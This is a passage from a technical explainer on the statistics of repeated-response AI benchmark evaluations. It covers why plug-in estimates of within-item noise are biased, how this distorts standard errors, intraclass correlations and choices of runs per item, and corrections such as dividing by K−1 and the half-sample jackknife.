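F. M. Lord studied this problem in psychological testing in the 1960s, where the data were people who each answered a few questions rather than items with a few responses each. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of estimating the distribution. The plug-in approach treats the observed item averages as the true success probabilities, and its error shrinks only like 1/√K, however many items there are. Fitting the whole distribution by maximum likelihood gives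 an error that shrinks like 1/K when N is much larger than K. Maximum likelihood can therefore do well on the same data if it estimates a distribution instead of N separate item means, though it still can't recover moments beyond the K-th. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that analysts commonly fill this gap by assuming a particular shape, such as a beta distribution.

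### Five passes out of five

Like item 4 in the five-item table, an item that a model answers correctly five times out of five shows no variance, even though the model might get it wrong on another try. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly would get all five right 59 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent chance would do so 33 percent of the time.

How close the model's success probability on such items is to 0 or 1 depends on the rest of the benchmark. In Miller's uniform example, the model's average success probability on the items it passes all five times is 6/7, or 86 percent. Their average response variance is 0.107, compared with 0.167 for all items. Together with the items the model fails all five times, they account for about a fifth of the benchmark's response variance, even though the five scores on each of these items are identical.

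In Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the outcome is probably close to certain for most of the unanimous items. The beta distribution they fitted for GPT-4.1 implies an average success probability of about 98 percent on problems the model passed five times. They warn that fits of this kind are sensitive to the estimate of B.

Tian and colleagues give an example at the other extreme. Someone flips many coins twice each, and about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and the rest once each way. These are the shares we would expect if nearly every coin were fair. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair, although an estimate from its two flips alone would put its chance of heads at 100%.

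The unbiased estimate of W also assigns zero to every unanimous item. The values for items with mixed results offset these zeros on average. At K = 2, an item with one right and one wrong answer gets a value of 0.5, twice the largest variance that a right-or-wrong score can have. The estimate makes sense only as an average over many items, so an evaluator shouldn't use the individual values to decide which items are noisy.

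### The danger of weighting items by precision

Giving more weight to items whose scores vary less can seem sensible. In Neyman and Scott's Example 1, where many laboratories measure one physical constant, maximum likelihood weights laboratories this way, dividing each one's weight by its estimated variance. The result is more accurate than a plain average if the laboratories' precisions differ enough and each laboratory takes enough measurements.

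With few measurements, however, errors in the estimated variances make the weights noisy. Suppose that all s laboratories are equally precise and take n measurements each. When s is large, the weighted estimate has variance σ²/(s(n − 2)), while the plain average has variance σ²/(sn). Weighting therefore increases the variance by 25 percent when n is 10 and by 67 percent when n is 5.

Right-or-wrong items make this worse. If an evaluator weights each item by 1 divided by its own observed variance, unanimous items get infinite weight. In the five-item table, items 1, 4 and 5 would get all the weight. The benchmark score would fall from 0.40 to 0.33, the average of one item with three right answers and two with none.

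Even if the true variances were known, weighting items by their inverse would bias the average score. The laboratories all measure the same constant, so changing their weights doesn't change what they estimate. But benchmark items have different means, and their variances depend on those means. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half the items and a 50 percent chance on the other half, so its expected score is 0.70. The response variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so inverse-variance weighting gives each easier item almost three times the weight of a harder one. With more items or more responses, the weighted average converges to 0.79 instead of 0.70.

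*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) describes the same problem in studies that combine results from many people, where weights based on the data can bias the average if effects and their variances are correlated. Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, separate two sources of bias. One comes from using the same data for the weights and the estimates, and the other from weights that depend on each group's true parameter. They propose weights that also allow for differences between groups, but their proof that these work well assumes that every group grows large, so it doesn't cover benchmarks with one to five responses per item.

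An evaluator who collects the same number of responses to every item has little reason to weight items unequally. Guerre and Wang show that the best constant weights are proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the between-group variance and the expected sampling variance. For items from one population, that sum is B + W/K for every item, so the best constant weights are equal and give the ordinary benchmark average.

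### Marks from 1 to 10

Many evaluations use graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 10 that a judge gives to essays. The factor (K − 1)/K holds for these too, but the mean no longer determines the variance, so each item can have two unknowns. For example, a model might get a 7 every time on one essay topic, and 4 and 10 equally often on another. The mean is 7 on both topics, but the variance is 0 on the first and 9 on the second.

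An item's mean mark still limits its response variance, because marks must fall between 1 and 10. If the mean is m, the variance can be at most (m − 1)(10 − m), which is 20.25 for a mean of 5.5 but only 4.25 for a mean of 9.5. A model in which difficulty shifts the marks without changing their variance therefore can't be exactly right near the top or bottom of the scale.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. It collected 100 responses from each model to each of ten prompts and scored their originality from 1 to 5. Its statistical model assumes the same response variance for every combination of model and prompt, but the paper also says that telling a model it is the most creative person on the planet raises the quality of its output and widens the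 spread. The figures given for this are variances between models, so they don't measure how much the spread of a single model's responses changed. Either way, with 100 responses per combination, the plug-in estimate of response noise would be only 1 percent too low.

An evaluator can still estimate W when item variances differ, and W is enough to compute the standard error of a fixed benchmark's average. But W can be misleading for a single item. Suppose half the topics have a response variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9, so W is 5. With four responses per topic, the standard error of a topic's average mark is 0.5 for the low-variance topics and 1.5 for the high-variance ones. Using W for every topic would give 1.1, which is more than twice the correct value for the low-variance topics and about a quarter too small for the high-variance ones.

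## Which evaluation results does the bias change, and which does it leave alone?

The noise missing from the plug-in estimate of W reappears in the plug-in estimate of B, which is the variance of the item averages. With many items, the two estimates converge to

Plug-in W: W − W/K

Plug-in B: B + W/K

The within-item and between-item parts sum to B + W, the true variance of a single response. This holds on any scoring scale, because the squared deviations of all NK scores from the benchmark average split exactly into deviations within items and deviations between item averages. The bias therefore lowers the within-item part and raises the between-item part by the same amount.

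Response noise therefore looks like differences in difficulty. In Miller's uniform example, the true item means have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, but the observed averages of two responses per item have one of 41 points. The benchmark therefore seems to have more very easy and very hard items than it actually has.

At K = 1, all of W moves into B. Haase and colleagues warn that if evaluators draw only one response per prompt, sampling noise gets absorbed into the apparent effects of models and prompts. In their experiment on uses for a plastic bottle, differences between repeated responses to the same prompt made up 34 percent of the variance in the number of ideas and 11 percent of the variance in originality.

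### The benchmark average and its standard error

The benchmark average doesn't use any variance estimate, so the bias doesn't affect it or a ranking based on it.

The item-clustered standard error needs no correction either. It uses the variance of the observed item averages, which converges to B + W/K. This overestimates B, but it is the correct variance to use for uncertainty about new items.

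This result can fail when an evaluator estimates the components separately. If the evaluator puts the plug-in values of B and W into (B + W/K)/N, the noise is counted twice, once in B and again in W/K. In the uniform example with K = 2, the numerator becomes 1/6 + 1/24 instead of 1/6, and the standard error is 12 percent too large. Zhou and colleagues describe a mild form of this double counting in a bootstrap interval that resamples problems and then runs. In their simulations, it made the interval 0.3 to 4.8 percent wider.

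### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

If the evaluator cares only about these N items, the variance of the average is W/(NK). This formula has no B term to offset the underestimate of W, so the plug-in standard error is too small by a factor of √((K − 1)/K).

Adding items shrinks the true and estimated standard errors at the same rate, so the confidence interval gets narrower but misses the true score just as often. In the uniform example with K = 2, the true standard error is 2.9 points at N = 100 and the plug-in estimate is 2.0. At N = 10,000, they are 0.29 and 0.20.

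A 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side of the average. At K = 2 this is only 1.39 true standard errors, and a normally distributed average falls within that distance of its expected value 83 percent of the time. The same calculation for other values of K gives:

| Responses per item (K) | Estimated standard error, as a share of the true one | Actual coverage of a 95% interval | False positives in a test at the 5% level |
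|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 82% | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | 89% | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% | 6% |

The last column applies to two models with the same expected score on a fixed benchmark. The variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of their W values, divided by NK, and both plug-in estimates of W are too small by the same proportion. With two responses per item, the evaluator would wrongly report a difference in about one in six such comparisons.

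These figures assume many items. With about a hundred, coverage can be lower still, because the estimate of W is noisy. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets for each of three models, with N = 99 and K = 5. Bootstrap intervals that in effect use the plug-in variance covered the true fixed-benchmark score 86.3 to 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 to 94.5 percent for intervals that used an unbiased estimate of W. The bias therefore lowered coverage by four or five percentage points, about what the table suggests for K = 5 when the corrected interval also covers less than 95 percent.

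An evaluator can make this mistake without thinking about maximum likelihood. Evaluators often report response noise by running the whole benchmark K times and giving the standard deviation of the K overall scores. If they divide by K instead of K − 1, as NumPy does by default, the variance estimate is again too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K.

Estimating the variance of the benchmark average from overall scores alone also wastes information, because each item provides independent evidence about noise. Wang simulated a benchmark with 100 items and five responses to each, then estimated this variance once from the five overall scores and once from the item-level scores. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second.

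Comparisons of noise between models are safer. If two models have the same K, both plug-in values of W are too small by the same proportion, so their ratio and the conclusion about which model is noisier are still right. If K differs, the bias makes the model with fewer responses per item look less noisy by comparison. A model with two responses per item would appear to have 47 percent less noise than an equally noisy model with 16.

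### How much more repetition would help

Evaluators also use W and B to decide whether to collect more responses per item. Both errors bias this decision in the same direction, because collecting more responses per item reduces W but not B.

The plug-in intraclass correlation follows directly from the transfer of W/K:

Plug-in correlation = true correlation + (1 − true correlation)/K

In the uniform example with K = 2, W/K happens to equal B, so the two components swap values.

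| Quantity | True value | Plug-in value at K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-item variance, W | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Between-item variance, B | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Variance of a single response, B + W | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of single-response variance that unlimited repetition removes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Best K if an item costs as much as ten responses | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Standard error for new items, N = 100 | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
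| Standard error for the fixed benchmark, N = 100 | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |

Zhou and colleagues call the largest factor by which repetition can reduce variance the *variance ceiling*. It equals 1 + W/B, or 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. In the uniform example the ceiling is 3, but the plug-in value is 1.5. An evaluator relying on the plug-in value would expect unlimited repetition to cut the variance of a one-response evaluation by a third, when it would cut it by two thirds.

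Choosing the wrong K reduces precision less than one might expect from these numbers. If an item costs as much as ten responses, the plug-in rule gives K = 2 and the correct rule gives 4 or 5. On the same budget, choosing 2 makes the variance 14 percent higher and the standard error 7 percent higher. But the plug-in rule always gives too small a K, and the error is largest in small pilot studies, which evaluators run to choose K.

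With many items, the plug-in ceiling can't exceed K. If all items are equally hard for a model, B is zero and unlimited repetition would remove all the variance. But a pilot with two responses per item would still give a ceiling of 2 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

This matters when evaluators use the correlation to rate reliability. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose publishing it alongside accuracy for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They rate reliability as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good at 0.75 or more. With plug-in estimates from two responses per item, no large benchmark would be rated poor. The uniform example, with a true value of 1/3, would be rated moderate instead of poor.

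Mustahsan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by running nearly all their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. However, their printed formula for B is the variance of the item averages, without subtracting W/K. This barely matters at K = 64. Subtracting W/K would lower their smallest correlation from 0.304 to about 0.296, if their estimate of W is unbiased.

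One system had only eight runs per question, to save money. At K = 8, the printed formula would turn a true correlation of 0.50 into 0.53, so that system would look slightly more consistent than an identical one with 64 runs per question.

The formula also matters for their advice about sample size. They report that the correlation stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needs at least 32 on complex reasoning. With the printed formula, a true correlation of 0.30 would come out at about 0.36 with eight runs and 0.31 with 32. Some of the stabilization could therefore be the bias shrinking as runs are added, which would take more runs on tasks with more response noise.

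*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) computes the correlation with a bias-corrected between-group variance, where each group consists of repeated runs of one agent configuration on one task. It also warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks could raise the correlation above its value on any single task, because differences between task averages would count as differences between configurations. More responses per group would not remove this separate source of inflation.

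### Two models that only seem to differ

Comparing two models on the same items is usually more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because the difficulty shared by both models cancels out. The remaining between-item variance is the variance of the difference between their item means. This is often small, so even a little noise wrongly counted as between-item variance can exceed it.

Suppose the two models have within-item variances W₁ and W₂, and each answers every item K times. The noise in the difference between their item averages has variance (W₁ + W₂)/K, so the plug-in estimate of between-item variance is too large by that amount. If the two models have identical item means, the true between-item variance of the difference is zero, but the estimate converges to (W₁ + W₂)/K.

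If two models have the same true accuracy on every item, the expected squared gap between their observed averages on an item is 1/6 in the uniform example with K = 2. This corresponds to a typical gap of 41 percentage points. The averages would differ on 47 percent of items, and on one item in 15, one model would get both responses right and the other would get both wrong. A benchmark with 3,000 items would have about 200 such cases, and an evaluator who read them might mistake chance differences for distinct strengths.

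The standard error of the difference between two models' average scores is still correct for new items. The evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each item, computes the standard deviation of those N differences, and divides by √N. As with a single model, the variance of the differences already includes the right amount of noise.

Miller recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores so that readers can calculate the standard error of the difference from the two separate standard errors. The observed correlation is the right one for that purpose, but it understates the extent to which the same items are hard for both models, because noise adds to each model's variance but not, on average, to the covariance between them. In the uniform example with K = 2, two models with identical item means would have an observed correlation of 0.5.

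Comparing a model with itself reverses the direction of the error. The difference between two independent responses by one model to the same item has variance 2W. Wang notes that applying the usual two-model formula to a single set of responses gives too small a value. The formula overestimates the covariance because the same noise appears on both sides of the comparison. It gives 2W(K − 1)/K, which is half the correct value at K = 2.

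The misplaced noise can also make a benchmark seem unable to give the precision an evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 items and wants a standard error of one percentage point for the difference between two models. Even with unlimited responses per item, this is possible only if the between-item variance of the difference is below 0.1. For the two models with identical item means, the plug-in estimate at K = 2 is 0.167, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that no number of responses per item is enough, when four would be.

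The between-prompt variance can determine whether collecting more responses is enough to detect a small difference. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) compared truncation samplers, which are rules for discarding unlikely words before a model picks the next one. By their best estimates, detecting a one-point difference would take 8 to 32 responses per prompt on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a small set of competition problems. If the variance is instead at the top of its confidence interval, no number of responses per prompt would be enough on AIME 2025.

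Wang's results suggest that how evaluators handle variance greatly affects which differences between models count as significant. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50 percent need to differ by about 11 percentage points for significance if the evaluator takes one response per problem and ignores the pairing. Accounting for the pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many responses per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

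The gain was larger when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the standard error from differences between items was about a sixth of the standard error from response noise. The variances differed by a factor of about 36, so unlimited repetition could make the total standard error about six times smaller. A plug-in analysis with five responses per item would overestimate the between-item variance by a factor of about eight, and repetition would appear to make the total standard error only about two times smaller.

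### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode results show roughly how much the bias matters in practice. In March 2026 they collected the 100 most recent public problems that did not require a paid account. They gave each problem to 16 models from five providers, using a detailed prompt and a minimal one, with five runs per prompt. They submitted every program to LeetCode's own judge and counted a run as correct only if the judge accepted the program. One model returned no response to one problem under one of the prompts, so they removed that problem for all models, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

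They used unbiased estimates throughout, with the K − 1 correction for W. For B, they subtracted the estimate of W/K from the variance of the problem averages. This can give a negative number when B is close to zero, but none of their 16 estimates was negative.

The medians cover 14 models, because the settings for the other two were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. With the detailed prompt, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74 and the median variance ceiling was 1.34. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. The minimal prompt gave similar medians, 0.77 and 1.29.

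Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent gave GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6 percent, a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The interval was 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the fixed benchmark. For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed benchmark. Using the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were too close to separate.

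Pooling is a separate mistake from the plug-in bias, because the pooled formula uses only the sum B + W, which the plug-in method estimates correctly. As K grows, the plug-in bias shrinks, but the pooling error for new items gets worse.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for an agent's average accuracy, but it can greatly understate the standard error for new questions. In their results at K = 64, GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2 percent on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. The pooled standard error is 1.2 percentage points, but for new questions of the same kind it would be about 7.8 points.

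With their median components, Zhou and colleagues' cost rule for the best K becomes K = 0.53√c, where c is the cost of a new problem measured in runs. Repetition is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem is best when a problem costs 88 runs. The exact choice matters little. Five runs would give an interval 1.3 percent wider than the best K would if problems actually cost ten times that much, and 9 percent wider if they cost a tenth as much.

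The median value of W was 0.051 and the median value of B was 0.180. Plug-in estimates would have turned these components into the following:

| Quantity | Unbiased components | Plug-in with five runs | Plug-in with two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-item variance, W | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Between-item variance, B | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.206 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Variance ceiling | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
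| Best K if a problem costs as much as 88 runs | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The correlation and ceiling in the first column differ slightly from the medians of 0.74 and 1.34 because the median of a ratio is not the ratio of the medians.

With five runs, an evaluator using the plug-in estimates would still conclude that repeating runs helps little and that four or five runs per problem are enough. With two runs, the evaluator would still reach the main conclusion, but the possible gain from repetition would look less than half as large as it is.

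Random error is also large on a benchmark of this size. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two runs on half the problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half, the two differed by about 0.25 on average. The plug-in bias at K = 2 is smaller, at 0.16. With thousands of problems, the random error would shrink and most of the remaining error would be bias.

A small W does not reduce the proportional error in the fixed-benchmark interval. With K = 5 runs per problem, the plug-in standard error would be 11 percent too small for every model, from Qwen-Turbo to Gemini 3 Flash, because that percentage depends only on K.

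### When response noise is a larger share

The bias had little effect on the estimate of B for the LeetCode problems because W was less than a third of B. The plug-in estimate of B is too large by a fraction W/(KB). With five responses per item (K = 5), the excess is 6 percent for Zhou and colleagues' median components and 40 percent for the uniform example. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, about the lowest value implied by Zhang and colleagues' MuSR results at temperature 0.7, the excess is 80 percent.

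With two responses per item, that correlation of 0.2 would appear to be 0.6. The evaluator would expect repetition to reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.7, when the true limit is 5. The error is smaller for a true correlation of 0.8, which would appear to be 0.9 and give an estimated limit of 1.11 instead of 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues warn against applying their ceilings to other settings, because they requested a temperature of 0.3 and many studies of repeated attempts use 0.6 to 1.0. Wang found that at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, response noise tends to exceed between-item variance when evaluators compare pairs of models. Plug-in estimates of B are least reliable in these comparisons, where extra responses also help most.

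However, a low temperature does not guarantee a small W. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran reasoning systems 30 times per configuration and tested a subset of them at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Overall scores varied about as much between runs at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Some of these systems call a model many times per answer, and commercial providers often don't guarantee identical output for identical requests. These results concern the spread of overall scores rather than W on individual items, but they are a reason to measure response noise directly even at temperature 0.

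## Which corrections remove the bias without assuming how item difficulty is distributed?

An evaluator can remove the bias by comparing responses to the same item. This requires at least two responses per item, but no assumption about how the item means are distributed. The means could be uniformly distributed, fall into an easy group and a hard group, or include a few extreme values.

In this made-up example, a judge marks four answers to each of four questions from 0 to 10.

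| Item | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Item average | Squared deviations from item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | | | | | | 48 |

The plug-in estimate of W is 48/16, or 3.

### Dividing by K − 1

Let Sᵢ be the sum of squared deviations for item i. Its expected value is K − 1 times the item's response variance, so Sᵢ/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance. Averaging over items gives an unbiased estimate of W:

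Ŵ = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ/(K − 1)

In the example, the item estimates are 1.33, 2.67, 8 and 4, so Ŵ is 4.

The next step is to estimate B. The item averages 8, 5, 5 and 2 have a variance of 6, dividing by N − 1. Call this variance V. Its expected value is B + W/K, so

B̂ = V − Ŵ/K

which is 6 − 4/4, or 5. Both estimates are unbiased if the responses are independent given the item and the items are independent draws from a population. Neither the marks nor the item means need to follow a normal distribution.

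The correction moves one unit of variance from B back to W and leaves their sum at 9. The intraclass correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.56. The standard error for the fixed benchmark rises from 0.43 to 0.50 marks, while the item-clustered standard error for new items stays at 1.22.

Statisticians call this approach the *method of moments*. It sets observed summaries, here the average within-item variance and the variance of the item averages, equal to their expected values and solves for the unknowns. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes it as needing less computation than fitting a full model but being cruder, because it uses only a few summaries of the data.

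The chapter uses the same subtraction to estimate how much models differ in ability. It fits an ability for each model, takes the variance of the fitted abilities, and subtracts the average of their squared standard errors. In that problem, unlike this one, adding items shrinks the plug-in bias, because each item is another measurement of the same model.

Removing the bias makes the estimate of W more variable. At K = 2, the correction doubles the plug-in estimate and therefore its standard deviation. In the earlier essay example with N = 100, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 14. For normal scores with equal variances and K = 2, the corrected estimate has a smaller average squared error than the plug-in estimate when there are more than six items.

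### When the estimate of B is negative

The estimate B̂ can be negative, even though B is a variance and can't be. Suppose a second model has the same response noise, with Ŵ = 4, but its item averages are 6, 5, 5 and 4. Their variance is 0.67, and subtracting Ŵ/K = 1 gives B̂ = −0.33. This is because the item averages happen to be closer together than we would expect from noise alone.

Estimates of B are often negative when B is small. If B is exactly zero, about half the estimates are negative, and the positive and negative errors cancel on average. Negative estimates are most likely for pairs of similar models, because the difference between their item means varies little from item to item.

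Many evaluators replace a negative estimate with zero. This truncation usually brings a single estimate closer to the truth, but it reintroduces some upward bias. For normal scores with N = 100, K = 2 and B = 0, the untruncated estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1W, and truncation raises its average from zero to about 0.04W. With 10,000 items, the truncated estimate averages 0.004W. The plug-in estimate averages 0.5W in both cases.

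Truncation does more harm when an evaluator averages many estimates. Sixteen models, for example, form 120 pairs, and truncating each pair's estimate before averaging introduces small upward errors that do not cancel. It is better to average the untruncated values and then truncate the average if necessary.

A truncated estimate can also distort the standard error for new items. In the second model's example, V/N gives a standard error of 0.41, while setting B to zero and computing (B + W/K)/N gives 0.50. An evaluator who needs only the standard error for new items can avoid this distortion by using V directly.

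If the estimate of B is zero, the estimated variance ceiling, 1 + W/B, is infinite. With few items, the true B could still be well above zero, meaning that the items differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should report how uncertain the estimate of B is.

### Using only differences between responses

An evaluator can also estimate W using only the differences between responses to the same item. As in the essay example, subtraction cancels the item mean, so half the average squared difference is an unbiased estimate of W.

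At K = 2, this gives the same answer as dividing by K − 1. If the two scores differ by d, each is d/2 from their average, so the squared deviations sum to d²/2. Dividing by K − 1, which is 1, leaves that unchanged. The first two responses to each item in the table differ by 2, 2, 4 and 4. The squares of these differences sum to 40, so the estimate of W is 40/8, or 5.

The four responses to each item form six pairs, so the four items give 24 squared differences. These sum to 192, and half their average is 4, the same as Ŵ. The two estimates are equal for any K, because the squared differences between all pairs of scores on an item sum to K times Sᵢ.

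The six pairs overlap, so their differences aren't independent. To write down a likelihood, we can replace each item's four scores with three combinations that don't overlap in this way:

(x₁ − x₂)/√2

(x₃ − x₄)/√2

(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2

The item mean cancels out of each of the three combinations. If the scores are normal with variance σ², the combinations are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For item 3, their squares are 8, 0 and 16, which sum to Sᵢ = 24. The whole table gives 12 such values. Their squares sum to 48, so the maximum likelihood estimate of σ² from these values is 48/12, or 4.

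This is *restricted maximum likelihood*, which uses only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the item means. Spanos recommended differencing for K = 2, and this method extends it to any K.

*Conditional likelihood* uses the probability of an item's scores given their average. For normal scores, this probability doesn't depend on the item's true mean, and maximising it over σ² again gives 4. Conditioning also works for some logistic models, where subtraction doesn't remove the item's difficulty.

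B can be estimated in a similar way, by multiplying different responses instead of subtracting them. The square of an item average is too large on average as an estimate of μᵢ², because it includes each response multiplied by itself. Wang leaves those terms out and averages only the products of two different responses:

((Σₖ xᵢₖ)² − Σₖ xᵢₖ²) / (K² − K)

For item 3, the sum of the scores is 20 and the sum of their squares is 124, so the formula gives (400 − 124)/12 = 23. Squaring the item's average score gives 25. The difference, 2, equals the item's estimated response variance of 8 divided by K. Multiplying different responses therefore makes the same correction as subtracting Ŵ/K.

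### The half-sample jackknife

Dividing by K − 1 works because we know what value the plug-in estimate converges to. *Estimating functions for repeated measures with incidental parameters* (Crowder, 2009) extends this idea to cases without a full likelihood. The method is to find the limit of a biased estimate and then transform the estimate so that it converges to the right value. In more complicated models, though, the limit can be hard to derive.

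The *jackknife* estimates the bias by applying the same estimator to smaller samples. The version that Dhaene and Jochmans, in *Split-Panel Jackknife Estimation of Fixed-Effect Models*, recommend splits each item's responses into two halves. The steps are:

1. Compute the plug-in estimate from all K responses.
2. Compute it separately from each half, keeping all N items in both.
3. Double the full estimate and subtract the average of the two half-sample estimates.

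If the bias is proportional to 1/K, it is twice as large in the half-samples, so it cancels in step 3. For the plug-in estimate of W, the bias is exactly −W/K with K responses and −2W/K with K/2. The result is therefore exactly unbiased:

2(W − W/K) − (W − 2W/K) = W

In the table, the full plug-in estimate is 3. The first two responses to each item give 2.5 and the last two give 0.5, for an average of 1.5. The jackknife estimate is 2 × 3 − 1.5 = 4.5.

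This differs from 4 because two unbiased estimates can differ on the same data set. Pairing response 1 with response 3 gives 4.0, and pairing it with response 4 gives 3.5. Averaging over all three splits gives 4, the same as dividing by K − 1. For normal scores at K = 4, the estimate from a single split has a variance 12.5 percent larger than that of the K − 1 estimate, so the jackknife has no advantage for W itself.

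The jackknife is more useful for quantities without a simple correction, although it is usually only approximate for them. For example, when all items have the same variance and N is large, the plug-in estimate of the standard deviation of response noise, √W, is 13 percent too small at K = 4. Applying the jackknife to the standard deviation instead gives an estimate that is 2.5 percent too large. At K = 8, the plug-in estimate is 6.5 percent too small and the jackknife estimate is 0.5 percent too large.

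The remaining error comes from terms in the bias that shrink faster than 1/K. Splitting the responses into halves removes the 1/K term but doubles the 1/K² term and reverses its sign. Dhaene and Jochmans show that splitting into more than two separate groups would make the remaining error larger, which is why they prefer halves.

The method was tested on 100 simulated units, each with its own unknown level. Each yes-or-no outcome affected the unit's next one, and the true size of that effect was 0.5.

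| Observations per unit | Average maximum-likelihood estimate | Average jackknife estimate | Coverage of 95% interval, maximum likelihood | Coverage of 95% interval, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.75 | 3% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 8% | 92% |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 19% | 93% |
| 18 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 35% | 94% |

The jackknife removes almost all of the bias with 12 or more observations per unit, but with six it overshoots by half the true value. In a similar simulation with 500 units and an additional explanatory variable, the jackknife interval for this effect covered the true value only 8 percent of the time with six observations per unit. Adding units narrows the interval but doesn't remove the remaining bias, so coverage can get worse. Unlike these outcomes, benchmark responses are normally independent, but the results are still a reason not to rely on the jackknife for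 complicated models when K is 4 or 5.

When K is odd, the two parts differ in size, so their estimates must be weighted by size. At K = 5, the parts have three and two responses, and the weights are 3/5 and 2/5. A simple average would make the jackknife estimate of W 1.7 percent too large. If the order of responses matters, the larger part can come first or second, and Dhaene and Jochmans average over both splits.

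If an estimator needs at least two responses, K = 3 is too small to split into separate halves. Dhaene and Jochmans suggest overlapping subsamples in that case, such as responses 1 and 2 together with responses 2 and 3. This increases the variance, by 50 percent in large samples when each subsample contains two thirds of the observations.

They also describe a version that corrects the log-likelihood before maximising it, so the result doesn't depend on whether the evaluator writes the model in terms of the variance or the standard deviation. With normal scores and many items, this version recovers both correctly, whereas applying the jackknife directly to the standard deviation leaves the 2.5 percent error at K = 4.

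Higgins (2026), in *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models*, builds a confidence interval from the same three estimates. The interval is centred on the jackknife estimate, and its half-width is half the absolute difference between the two half-sample estimates, multiplied by a value from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For a 95% interval that value is 12.7, so the interval for W in the example would be 4.5 ± 12.7. Using more subsamples makes such intervals narrower, but Higgins's proof assumes that N and K both grow, so it doesn't cover large benchmarks with a small, fixed K.

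### When items have different numbers of responses

Evaluators don't always have the same number of responses to every item, because some runs fail or the budget runs out. Suppose the evaluator in the example collected only the first two responses to each of items 1 and 2. Let Kᵢ be the number of responses to item i.

| Item | Kᵢ | Sᵢ | Estimated response variance, Sᵢ/(Kᵢ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
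| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

One option is to pool by degrees of freedom, dividing the sum of Sᵢ by the sum of (Kᵢ − 1), which gives 40/8 = 5. The other is to average the four item variances with equal weight, which gives 4.

If all items have the same response variance, both methods estimate it without bias, but pooling is more precise. With these values of Kᵢ and normally distributed scores, the variance of the equally weighted estimate would be a third higher than that of the pooled estimate. If response variances differ, the two methods estimate different quantities. Equal weighting still estimates W, but pooling gives an item with four responses three times as much weight as an item with two. Adding items in the same proportions would not make the two estimates converge.

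For the standard error of a fixed benchmark, the evaluator needs neither version of W. If the benchmark score gives each item equal weight, its estimated variance is

(1/N²) Σᵢ Sᵢ / (Kᵢ(Kᵢ − 1))

In the example this is 5/16, for a standard error of 0.56. To estimate B, the evaluator divides each item's estimated variance by its own Kᵢ, averages the results, and subtracts that average from the variance of the item averages. The item averages are now 8, 4, 5 and 2, with a variance of 6.25, and the average to subtract is 1.25, so B̂ is again 5.

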